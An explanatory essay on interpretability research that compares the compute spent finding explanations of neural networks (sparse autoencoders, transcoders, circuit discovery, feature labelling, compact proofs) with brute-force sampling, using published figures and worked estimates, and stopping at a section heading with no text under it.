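# Counting the compute spent searching for an explanation of a neural network

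## What does it mean to charge an explanation for the search that found it?

A trained neural network is a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output using a very large number of learned values, called weights. Training finds the weights automatically, so the people who build a network can run it without knowing how it arrives at its outputs. Interpretability research tries to explain how by studying the network's internals, which takes computation beyond what training used. Should that computation count when someone compares the finished explanation with simply running the network and recording its outputs?

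*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a language model produces a given output. Wu and Hilton fixed a rule for drawing random inputs, chose a target token (a word or word fragment from the model's vocabulary), and asked how likely the model is to rank that token first as the next token. Their models were small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight input rules and counted how often each token ranked first.

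Counting requires no knowledge of a model's insides, but someone who has that knowledge can sometimes do far better. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives a toy example. Suppose a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a flag is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Estimating that by running the model would take roughly 10^18 runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

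Those three million runs are the compute needed to use the explanation. They don't include the compute needed to discover that the detector is a conjunction and that its conditions are independent. Both facts are given in the toy case, but someone has to discover them in a real network.

### Explanations and their usual forms

From here on, an explanation means any object that lets someone answer questions about a network from its structure. People need not be able to read it. The Alignment Research Center expects that a full explanation could be as large and as opaque as the network, and that an algorithm would read it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also defines understanding by its uses, chiefly the ability to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

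A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a few active features out of many. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, which minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁, where z is the activation vector, ẑ the reconstruction, h(z) the list of feature strengths and α the weight of the penalty on active features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, which single neurons mostly don't.

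A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that someone claims produces a given behaviour. The usual way to look for one is to replace a component's activation with one taken from a different input and measure how much the output changes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that doing this separately for every candidate connection takes more compute as the number of components grows.

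In automated labelling, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature or neuron and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a person or another model tries to predict from it where the feature or neuron will be active.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. For example, a circuit that consists of 50 of a network's 10,000 connections takes at most 700 bits if each connection has a 14-bit number. This length doesn't depend on how long it took to find the circuit.

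### Two kinds of brute force

Brute-force analysis answers a question by running the network. In its exhaustive form, it takes one run per possible input and gives an exact answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked with networks small enough for this, one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 such inputs, a little under 17 million, and the researchers estimated that checking them all takes about 2^47 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). They found the exhaustive check feasible for inputs of at most four numbers. Wu and Hilton's language models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which can form about 5.4 × 10^18 four-token sequences.

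Random sampling settles for an estimate. Draw n inputs independently, run the network on each and average the outputs. The average has no systematic bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, and the variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance σ² of a single output divided by n:

expected squared error = σ² / n

For a yes-or-no question whose true frequency is p, σ² equals p(1 − p). If a model produces the output on 10% of inputs, σ² is 0.09, and 900 runs bring the expected squared error down to 0.0001, a typical error of one percentage point. Halving the typical error takes four times as many runs, 3,600. The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so sampling remains usable even when there are too many inputs to check them all.

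Plain sampling works poorly for rare outputs. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each estimation method 2^16 (65,536) model calls. If the true probability is one in a million, that many plain runs produce no instance of the output about 94% of the time, and the typical error is about four times the probability itself. Guessing zero without running the model would give a smaller expected squared error (10^-12 against 1.5 × 10^-11), an oddity of very rare events that *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also points out. It therefore makes more sense to measure error relative to the true value, and getting within about 10% of a one-in-a-million probability takes around 10^8 runs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) study the same range of probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and treat plain sampling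 there as infeasible. Much of the appeal of reasoning from the model's structure is that it could yield an estimate without a single sample in which the model misbehaves, as the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* stresses.

The compute needed for brute force depends on the accuracy required and the sampling method. If one run takes c units of compute and the acceptable expected squared error is e, plain sampling takes cσ²/e. Wu and Hilton got better results on the same budget with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution tilted towards the target output and then reweights the results to correct for the tilt. An explanation that beats plain sampling may therefore not beat importance sampling.

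### Three ways to keep the accounts

Four quantities are enough to set up the comparison. The first three are amounts of machine compute.

- **S**, search compute: all compute spent to find the explanation, including failed runs and settings that someone tried and dropped.
- **u**, use compute: the compute spent to answer one question with the explanation already in hand.
- **b**: the compute that brute-force analysis spends on one question, to the same accuracy.
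- **N**: the number of questions the explanation will serve.

The split between S and u follows how researchers describe their own work. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the Alignment Research Center's executive director, presents the center's agenda as building techniques to find explanations and then using those explanations to detect and address misalignment.

S includes failed attempts because nobody could have known in advance to skip them. For example, finding a good α in the SAE formula generally means training with several values, since too high a value throws away information and too low a value leaves too many features active. For circuits, the discarded work is hard to see because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, researchers seldom publish the repeated guessing and testing that led to their final description. The search also takes human working time, often a considerable amount,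 but S is measured in machine compute.

Work counts towards u if the next question would require doing it again, and towards S otherwise. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition is an example, though the explanation it builds is thin. The method collects the model's final activations on n random inputs. For a given target token, it then picks a direction, splits every activation vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, and combines each part with every remainder as though the two were independent. This gives n² synthetic activations, and the method estimates the token's probability as the share of them that would make the model output it. The real activations would do equally well for another token, so the compute spent collecting them goes into S. The direction changes with the token, so the compute spent choosing it, splitting the vectors and calculating the share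 goes into u.

That method assumes independence, and Parulekar and Liu found that the resulting errors are mainly overestimates of rare events. A low u means little if the answers are inaccurate, so b has to refer to the same accuracy.

There are then three rules for deciding whether the explanation is cheaper than brute force:

| Rule | Charge per question | The explanation is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
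| Free-search accounting | u | u < b |
| One-off accounting | S + u | S + u < b |
| Amortized accounting | S/N + u | S/N + u < b |

They are really one rule with different values of N. Answering N questions costs S + Nu in total, since the search happens once, and dividing by N gives S/N + u. Set N = 1 and the charge is S + u, which is one-off accounting. Let N grow without bound and S/N shrinks to nothing, leaving u, which is free-search accounting. Someone who ignores the search is in effect assuming that the explanation will answer an unlimited number of questions. Someone who charges it in full is assuming that nobody will ever use the explanation again. (The formula takes u and b to be the same for every question; where they vary, averages will do.)

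The networks that pick the largest of four numbers show how much can depend on N. Gross and colleagues found that such a network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. They used this to build a proof that takes about 2^25 operations to run and guarantees, on average, an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The exhaustive check takes 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. A person who needs the exact figure still has to run the exhaustive check, but for a person content with the guarantee, b is 2^47 and u is 2^25.

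The 2^25 operations cover running the proof but not interpreting the network. Suppose, for illustration, that the search took 2^50 operations. Under free-search accounting, the exhaustive check takes about four million times as many operations as the proof, but under one-off accounting the explanation takes eight times as many as the check. However, Gross and colleagues worked out their interpretation on one network and then confirmed that it held for all 151 they had trained from different random starting points. If the accuracy of each network counts as one question, then N = 151 and the explanation takes about 7.5 × 10^12 operations per question. The exhaustive check takes 1.4 × 10^14, nearly twenty times as many.

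An explanation with u greater than b loses under all three rules, however many questions there are, and one with S + u below b wins under all three. The outcome depends on the rule only when b lies between u and S + u. In that range, the explanation uses more compute than the alternative at first, but less after a certain number of questions, its break-even number. The range is exactly S wide, so the more compute the search takes, the more often the outcome depends on the rule. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a simple layered network with random weights by computing summary statistics of its activations, layer by layer, directly from the weights. This method doesn't search for an explanation of the particular network, so S is zero, the range vanishes, and the three rules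 give the same result.

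## How much compute does the search take?

The search for an explanation takes roughly the compute of one run times the number of runs. The compute of one run can be calculated from the sizes of the network and the explanation. The number of runs is harder to find out because researchers mostly publish the runs that worked.

### Training sparse autoencoders

Running a language model with P weights takes about 2P operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6P operations per token, with 2P for the forward pass, which produces the output, and 4P for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight.

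The same count applies to an SAE. Its encoder turns d activations into m feature strengths, and its decoder turns the m strengths back into d numbers, so it has about 2dm weights. The number m is its width. Training it on one token's activations takes about 6 × 2dm = 12dm operations. If T is the number of tokens, a set of SAEs of the same width costs about

S ≈ 2PT + 12dmT × (places in the model) × (settings tried)

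The term 2PT, for running the model, appears only once because all the SAEs can learn from the same recorded activations.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions of a large suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, which have about 2.6, 9 and 27 billion weights. The suite covers three places in every layer of the two smaller models and in three layers of the largest. The SAEs have widths from 16,384 to about a million, and the researchers trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The main release has more than 400 SAEs. Including versions with different sparsity penalties, there are over 2,000, or about five for each position and width.

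For one SAE of width 131,072 on the 9B model, where d is 3,584, the formula gives 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 5.6 × 10^9 operations per token, or 4.5 × 10^19 for 8 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE of that width in 45 milliseconds, on eight chips running at 50.8% of their peak speed. With a peak of 123 trillion operations per second per chip, that comes to 5.5 × 10^9 operations per token, which agrees with the formula.

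The totals below come from repeating the same calculation for every SAE on their list. The figures for training the models themselves are based on 6P per token and 2, 8 and 13 trillion training tokens.

| Gemma 2 model | SAEs, one sparsity setting | SAEs, five settings | Training the model | SAEs as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, every layer | 2.9 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 46% |
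| 9B, every layer | 8.9 × 10^21 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 10% |
| 27B, three layers | 1.7 × 10^20 | 8.7 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.04% |

The whole suite took about 6.0 × 10^22 operations. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that it used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is 6.3 × 10^22 operations or more. Google DeepMind (2024) gives a figure of about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, or 6.5 × 10^22 operations. That percentage leaves out the compute for distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. Including that compute would raise the model's training total and lower the SAEs' share.

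The share is so high for the 2B model partly because Google trained that model on a quarter as many tokens as the 9B one. Nearly half of the SAE compute for the 2B model also went into the million-wide SAEs, which cover only three layers. The share depends heavily on how long the SAEs train. Most SAEs for the 9B model trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens, a tenth of a percent or less of the model's own training tokens. If the 131,072-wide SAEs had trained on 1.5% of the model's tokens, they would have taken about as much compute to train as the model did.

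Running the model accounts for less than 2% of the total here because hundreds of SAEs shared the recorded activations. For someone training only one narrow SAE, running the model would take most of the compute. The 9B model takes 1.8 × 10^10 operations per token, about 26 times as many as training a 16,384-wide SAE on its activations. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to avoid running the model repeatedly.

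Nobody has settled how wide an SAE needs to be, and wider SAEs pick up features that narrower ones miss. At Google DeepMind's settings, going from the narrowest SAE to the widest multiplies the width by 64 and the number of training tokens by four, so the compute increases 256-fold. Any figure for S therefore applies only to a particular level of detail.

#### Features that span several layers

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a component's output from its input, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

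The extra connections take a lot of compute. In a model with L layers, each feature has one encoder vector and an average of (L + 1)/2 decoder vectors, so a transcoder with M features in total has about dM(L + 3)/2 weights. At six operations per weight, training takes about 3dM(L + 3) operations per token. For Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, 2 million features and a billion training tokens, this comes to 4.0 × 10^20 operations.

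Ameisen and colleagues' own estimate for that case is 3.8 × 10^20 operations, or about 210 hours on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10^21 operations and 3,844 hours. These figures are 1.2% and 1.6% of the compute used to train the two models. The resulting explanation is partial, however. When the researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder trained to imitate them, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

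In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders for five newer models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. They confirm that the compute for multi-layer transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers if the computer multiplies by every weight. Because most features are inactive on any given token, they used code that skips the multiplications by zero, which made the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

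A similar saving should be possible for ordinary SAEs. The encoder's forward pass must cover every feature to determine which ones are active, but that takes only 2dm of the 12dm operations. Skipping inactive features everywhere else could reduce the compute to a little over a sixth of the full amount. Some training methods also send corrections to inactive features, and researchers would first have to test whether dropping these does harm. Until then, the 12dm formula is a reasonable guide, and S depends on the quality of the code as well as on the network.

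### Finding circuits

Training an SAE takes the same amount of compute whatever its features turn out to mean. The compute needed to find a circuit depends on how many connections someone considers and how they test them.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the practice of testing connections one at a time. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs prompts that bring out a behaviour, similar prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection it substitutes the signal from the second kind of prompt, runs the model and measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the substitution increases that distance by less than τ, ACDC deletes the connection permanently.

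With E connections, n prompts of t tokens each and K thresholds to try, the search takes up to

S ≈ E × n × t × 2P × K

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, which they divided into about 32,000 connections. One behaviour they examined was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. If the search used 100 prompts of 15 tokens each (sizes chosen here for illustration), it took about 1.2 × 10^16 operations per threshold, a few thousand times less than training the 131,072-wide SAE above.

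The search takes much more compute with larger models and finer parts, because E and P both grow. Suppose someone has a 16,384-wide SAE at each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and wants to know which features in the earlier layer affect which features in the later one. There are 2.7 × 10^8 possible pairs. Testing each pair on the same 1,500 tokens would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, around 7% of the model's training compute, for one behaviour and one pair of layers. Leaving out features that never activate on the prompts would reduce this, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of features.

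#### Gradients instead of separate tests

Attribution patching gets round the problem by estimating all the effects at once. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the altered prompt and y the output measure, then

effect of the replacement ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

The derivative ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. One forward pass on each prompt supplies a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every derivative. According to Yin and colleagues, a widely used refinement of the method also needs two forward passes and one backward pass per example. The backward pass can leave the weights alone, so it costs about the same as a forward pass, and the total is about 6P per token:

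S ≈ n × t × 6P

E no longer appears, apart from some bookkeeping. For GPT-2 Small, three passes replace up to 32,000, a saving of about 10,000 times.

The formula saves compute but loses accuracy, because it treats the output as a straight-line function of each activation. This approximation can be badly wrong when a′ is far from a. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on either slow searches or inaccurate approximations. They turn the search into an optimisation problem. Methods of this kind attach an adjustable gate to every connection and train the gates, closing as many as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Each training step requires a forward and a backward pass, and with SAE features the number of gates again grows with the square of the number of features.

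Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, needs no backward pass. It records activations during ordinary runs, then uses regression to predict each later feature from a small number of earlier ones. For two SAEs with D features each and M observations, the number of operations in the regression grows as MD²/√ε, where ε is the tolerated distance from the best possible fit. With D = 16,384, M = 1,500 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10^12 operations before constant factors, compared with 2 × 10^21 for one-at-a-time testing of the same pair of layers. Recording the activations takes roughly as many operations as the regression.

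On a benchmark with 16 artificial networks and one real language task, CircuitLasso recovered circuits about as accurately as gradient methods and in less time. But its regression finds activations that rise and fall together roughly linearly, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that it measures each connection's causal effect. They also note that their method lacks the guarantees of faithfulness to the model's behaviour that gate-training methods offer. If a question depends on such a guarantee, checking the circuit would take more compute.

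Ameisen and colleagues split the work differently. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, then trace how its active features lead to one output on one prompt. Tracing takes up to one backward pass per active feature, and about a hundred features are active per token. A 20-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B would therefore need about 2,000 passes, or about 2 × 10^14 operations. Each prompt needs its own tracing, so this compute counts towards u. Training the transcoder took over a million times as much compute, which counts towards S.

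### How hard is the smallest circuit?

All these methods are shortcuts, and none guarantees finding the smallest set of parts that produces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how much compute such a guarantee would take in the worst case.

Adolfi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of neurons in a simple layered network, and call it sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all other neurons are switched off. The task is to find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons for one particular input. Checking a candidate takes one run, but trying every possibility is impractical because a network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows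 only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a candidate may require exhaustive analysis. Adolfi and colleagues place this version of the search problem in an even harder complexity class. Finding an explanation could then be harder than running the exhaustive analysis it was meant to replace.

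The search is still hard when the network is shallow or when we look only for small circuits. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help in general either, because the researchers also rule out efficient algorithms with several standard kinds of approximation guarantee.

It is easy to find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. The search switches off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switches the last one back on. The neurons now active reproduce the original output, and removing the restored neuron changes it. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

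They think ACDC works for much the same reason. It removes one part at a time, and the number of steps it takes grows only as a power of the network's size, so it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would also explain why automated searches often return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the test set.

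These results don't give a value of S for any real network. They concern the worst case over all possible weights, and training might produce networks that are much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also point out that some of the single-input problems can be translated into logic puzzles for which good solvers already exist. Searches that use different amounts of compute may also produce different things. The 6P-per-token figure is the compute needed to rank connections by estimated importance, not to find the smallest faithful circuit.

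### Labelling features

An explanation that people are meant to read generally needs labels for its features, and there are too many features to label by hand.

Automated labelling needs one call to a language model to describe a feature and at least one more to score the description. McDougall and colleagues also show the explaining model passages in which the feature is inactive, and they ask the scoring model to pick the activating passages out of a shuffled set. If the explaining model has P_e weights and handles t_e tokens, and the scoring model has P_s weights and handles t_s tokens in each of k calls, labelling F features takes about

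S ≈ F × (2P_e t_e + k × 2P_s t_s)

Collecting the passages takes little compute by comparison, since one run over a sample of text covers every feature. McDougall and colleagues measured how often features activate on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. Running a 9-billion-weight model over that much text takes around 9 × 10^17 operations. Very rare features need a larger sample, because a feature active on one token in ten million would appear only about five times in a sample this size.

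Compute totals are much harder to find for labelling than for training, but an example with assumed sizes gives the scale. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights both explains and scores each feature, using one call of 2,000 tokens for each task. Labelling a feature then takes 5.6 × 10^14 operations. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 30 million features, so labelling them all would take about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. Training the SAEs that contain them took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations at one sparsity setting.

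Labelling features can take more compute than finding them. Training takes 12dT operations per feature, whatever the width of the SAE. For the 9B model and 8 billion tokens, that is 3.4 × 10^14 operations, less than the two calls that label and score the feature. A labelling model with 8 billion weights would reduce the labelling compute to 6.4 × 10^13 operations per feature, while using five scoring calls instead of one would triple the original labelling figure.

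Researchers can label features as they need them instead of labelling them all in advance. When Ameisen and colleagues trace a prompt and discard the unimportant features, hundreds remain. Labelling 300 features takes 1.7 × 10^17 operations in the example above, a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to label the full set. The labels remain available for later questions, so they still belong in S, but S grows gradually as people ask about new parts of the network.

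### Do the published totals include failed runs?

The published figures mostly fall short of the full S, to different degrees.

The Gemma Scope totals include the runs with different sparsity penalties, because Lieberum and colleagues released several versions of each SAE instead of choosing one. They also tried several values of another training setting, the bandwidth, on multiple layers before fixing it at 0.001. It's doubtful whether the totals include those trials. The released SAEs account for about 6.0 × 10^22 operations, and the two published percentages imply totals of 6.3 and 6.5 × 10^22. Discarded runs could therefore make up at most a tenth of the total, and possibly none of it, since the percentages are rounded and the count of five sparsity settings is approximate.

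Ameisen and colleagues state that each of their estimates for Gemma 2 covers a single run, so the estimates leave out tuning and failed runs. For their own research, they trained transcoders of several sizes, from 300,000 features up to 10 million on the 18-layer model and 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They also did a preliminary investigation of what gave interpretable results before choosing how many features should be active. If a team explaining Gemma 2 9B discarded ten full-size runs before the one it kept, S would rise from 6.9 × 10^21 to 7.6 × 10^22, or from 1.6% of the model's training compute to 18%.

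Failed runs may use much less compute than that, because it is sensible to experiment on a small scale first. At Google DeepMind's settings, 256 failed runs with the narrowest SAE use as much compute as one run with the widest. We can therefore infer little about S from the number of failed runs unless we also know their sizes.

Circuit searches have a similar problem. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's success depended on the threshold, how they measured the output and which altered prompts they used. In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the connections also affected the result. They describe researchers repeating the whole process with slightly different prompts or a finer division of the network until they are satisfied with the explanation. A formula for one pass through the network doesn't count those repetitions. The repetitions would take little machine compute with gradient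 methods, but when connections are tested one at a time, each repetition takes as much as the original search.

It's also unclear where one search ends and another begins. McDougall and colleagues used the same bandwidth and learning rate for Gemma Scope 2 as Lieberum and colleagues did for the first suite, so compute used for tuning on Gemma 2 also helped to explain Gemma 3. They also built their multi-layer transcoders from single-layer ones they had already trained. Adding all of the earlier compute to the total for each later explanation would count it several times, but leaving it out would understate how much compute the later explanations took.

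A workable rule is to count every run on the network being explained, including failed ones, toward the explanation's compute, and to list the compute for developing the method separately. If several explanations of that network share a run, as Gemma Scope's SAEs share the recorded activations, that run should be counted once in their combined total. People who publish an explanation could then report the compute for the final run and the compute for everything they ran on that network, so readers would no longer have to guess how many other attempts were made.

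## Do existing measures of a good explanation include the search?

Publishing the compute used in a search changes little if nobody considers it when judging the explanation. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to score explanations numerically, and none includes the search compute, S. Compact proofs include the compute needed to use the explanation, u, while surprise accounting and description-length scores for SAEs count only bits.

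### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues used the networks that pick the largest of four numbers to study how to grade explanations. They turned each explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. An explanation gets a good grade if the proof is short and the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The argument proves that the bound holds for any weights. The argument is short compared with the record of running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

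The trivial proof takes no operations and shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof checks every input. Someone who knows nothing about the network can get a result in between by checking some inputs and assuming that the network fails on the rest. If the network is always right, checking half of the inputs proves that accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation has to prove a higher minimum accuracy than this with the same number of operations.

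#### The experiment

Each network has a single attention head, the component that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. Inputs have length K = 4 and use a vocabulary of 64 numbers, so an exhaustive check runs the network on 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues trained each of the 151 networks on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

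In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the order of the numbers in the sequence hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these findings, and the finding that the head copies what it attends to, to develop 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 "subcubic" ones. "Cubic" and "subcubic" describe how the number of operations grows with the size of the vocabulary.

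The cubic proof uses simplified sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues show that if the network gets the simplified versions of a sequence right, it also gets the original sequence right. That leaves at most about a million cases to check instead of 16.8 million, and each case takes less work because the program multiplies the weight matrices once and reuses the results.

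Subcubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. For example, they lump together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst of them. Some also replace a matrix with its main component and put a limit on the error. The averages over the 151 networks show how much these shortcuts cost:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) |
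| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |
| Trivial | 0 | 0% |

Going from brute force to the cubic proof lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Going from the cubic proof to the subcubic proof cuts the operations only sixteenfold but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

Proofs of the same length can guarantee very different levels of accuracy. When two quantities depend on the same number, a proof that takes the worst case of each separately may assume two different values for that number, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues reduce this effect by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the subcubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy, for about the same number of operations.

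There is also some evidence that the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is. Many subcubic proofs assume that a single component accounts for the attention pattern. The guarantee tended to be higher in networks where that component was more dominant, although even in the group of proofs where this relationship was clearest, dominance explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

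#### Structureless noise

The attention pattern depends on a product of four matrices. The main component of this product is about 620 times as large as the next one, and the rest looks like random noise with almost no effect.

Proving that it does almost nothing is the hard part. If the program approximates each of the four matrices separately, the proof has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and can make the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors stay small, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication.

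Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise and suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, a longer search won't always help, because there may be no compact proof to find.

#### Adding the search

Compact proofs leave out the search by design. In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), the project's leader distinguished the time needed to check a proof from the time needed to find it. The measure counts only the checking time, so it also leaves out the work of finding any complicated string the proof contains. Computer scientists call such a string advice. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average behaviour, also allows advice.

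The same rule applies to single steps within the proofs. Some strategies use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding a matrix's main components. Gross and colleagues count the operations needed to verify the decomposition but not those needed to compute it.

Finding the strategies was largely human work. Gross told Filan that he would first decide how fast the number of operations could grow with the vocabulary, then work out how much of each part of the network he could capture within that limit. The paper gives a total of less than 1,000 CPU-hours (hours on one processor) for all the experiments, including training the networks, interpreting them and running the proofs. It gives no separate figure for the search, and it's unclear whether the total includes abandoned experiments.

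Some of the compute spent on the search can be estimated. Running the cubic proof and all 100 subcubic ones on a network takes roughly 4.5 × 10^8 operations, about 1/300,000 of the compute for an exhaustive check, so trying strategies that gave poor guarantees added very little. Testing the interpretation may have taken far more. For example, Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on position and found that average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. If they measured this on all inputs, that one test took about as much compute as an exhaustive check of every network.

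With K = 4 and 151 networks, the cubic proof beats exhaustive checking under amortized accounting if

S < 151 × (2^47 − 2^25) ≈ 2.1 × 10^16 operations

The published 2^47 may be too high, though. The networks have 8,320 weights, so by the rule of two operations per weight per token, a four-token input takes about 67,000 operations and the exhaustive check takes about 2^40. The limit on S would then be only 1.7 × 10^14.

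The timings are also inconclusive. Gross estimated that an exhaustive check takes 60 to 90 seconds, or about four hours at most for 151 networks. If that estimate is for one processor and the search used the full 1,000 CPU-hours, the proofs would have to cover between 40,000 and 60,000 networks to save as much compute as the search used. If the search took two hours, the proofs had already saved more than that.

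Longer inputs make the comparison much easier. Because the mathematical argument holds for any weights, a new network needs only a new run of the program. Gross and colleagues reused their strategies on another 604 networks, 151 for each of four larger versions of the task:

| K | Vocabulary | Possible inputs | Exhaustive check | Cubic proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% |
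| 5 | 64 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 64 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% |

An exhaustive check with K = 10 and the smaller vocabulary would take over thirty times the compute used to train Gemma 2 27B. Any search that fits into 1,000 CPU-hours uses far less, so the proofs take less compute than the exhaustive check under all three accounting rules, even for a single network. But nobody would run such a check. Gross and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the accuracy of the larger networks, which is the sensible choice for anyone who doesn't need a guarantee.

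#### Proofs from crosscoders

The search is harder to ignore in a newer version of the method, which Gross described to Filan. It uses a crosscoder, an SAE that learns from the activations of all layers joined together. The proof has to list the features active on each item in a dataset, which requires running the network on the whole dataset.

S is then at least as large as b, because brute force also consists of running the network on the whole dataset. Under one-off accounting, such a proof can never take less compute than brute force. Gross suggested that sampling could reduce the compute needed for this step, but the result would then be probabilistic.

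Even ignoring the compute spent on the search, the proof saves compute only on large datasets. It checks how each pair of features interacts, which takes about as many runs of the network as the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million runs, so the dataset must have more than 100 million items. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which adopts this approach, still measures compactness by the operations needed to verify a guarantee.

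Leaving out the search is reasonable if the aim is to grade explanations. Two explanations that give the same guarantee for the same number of operations contain the same amount of understanding, even if one took a thousand times as much compute to find. Gross also wants a target for AI systems that produce explanations automatically, so that people can check the result without trusting the system. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations that researchers have found by other means. But an explanation can get a good grade whether or not producing it saved compute.

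### Surprise accounting

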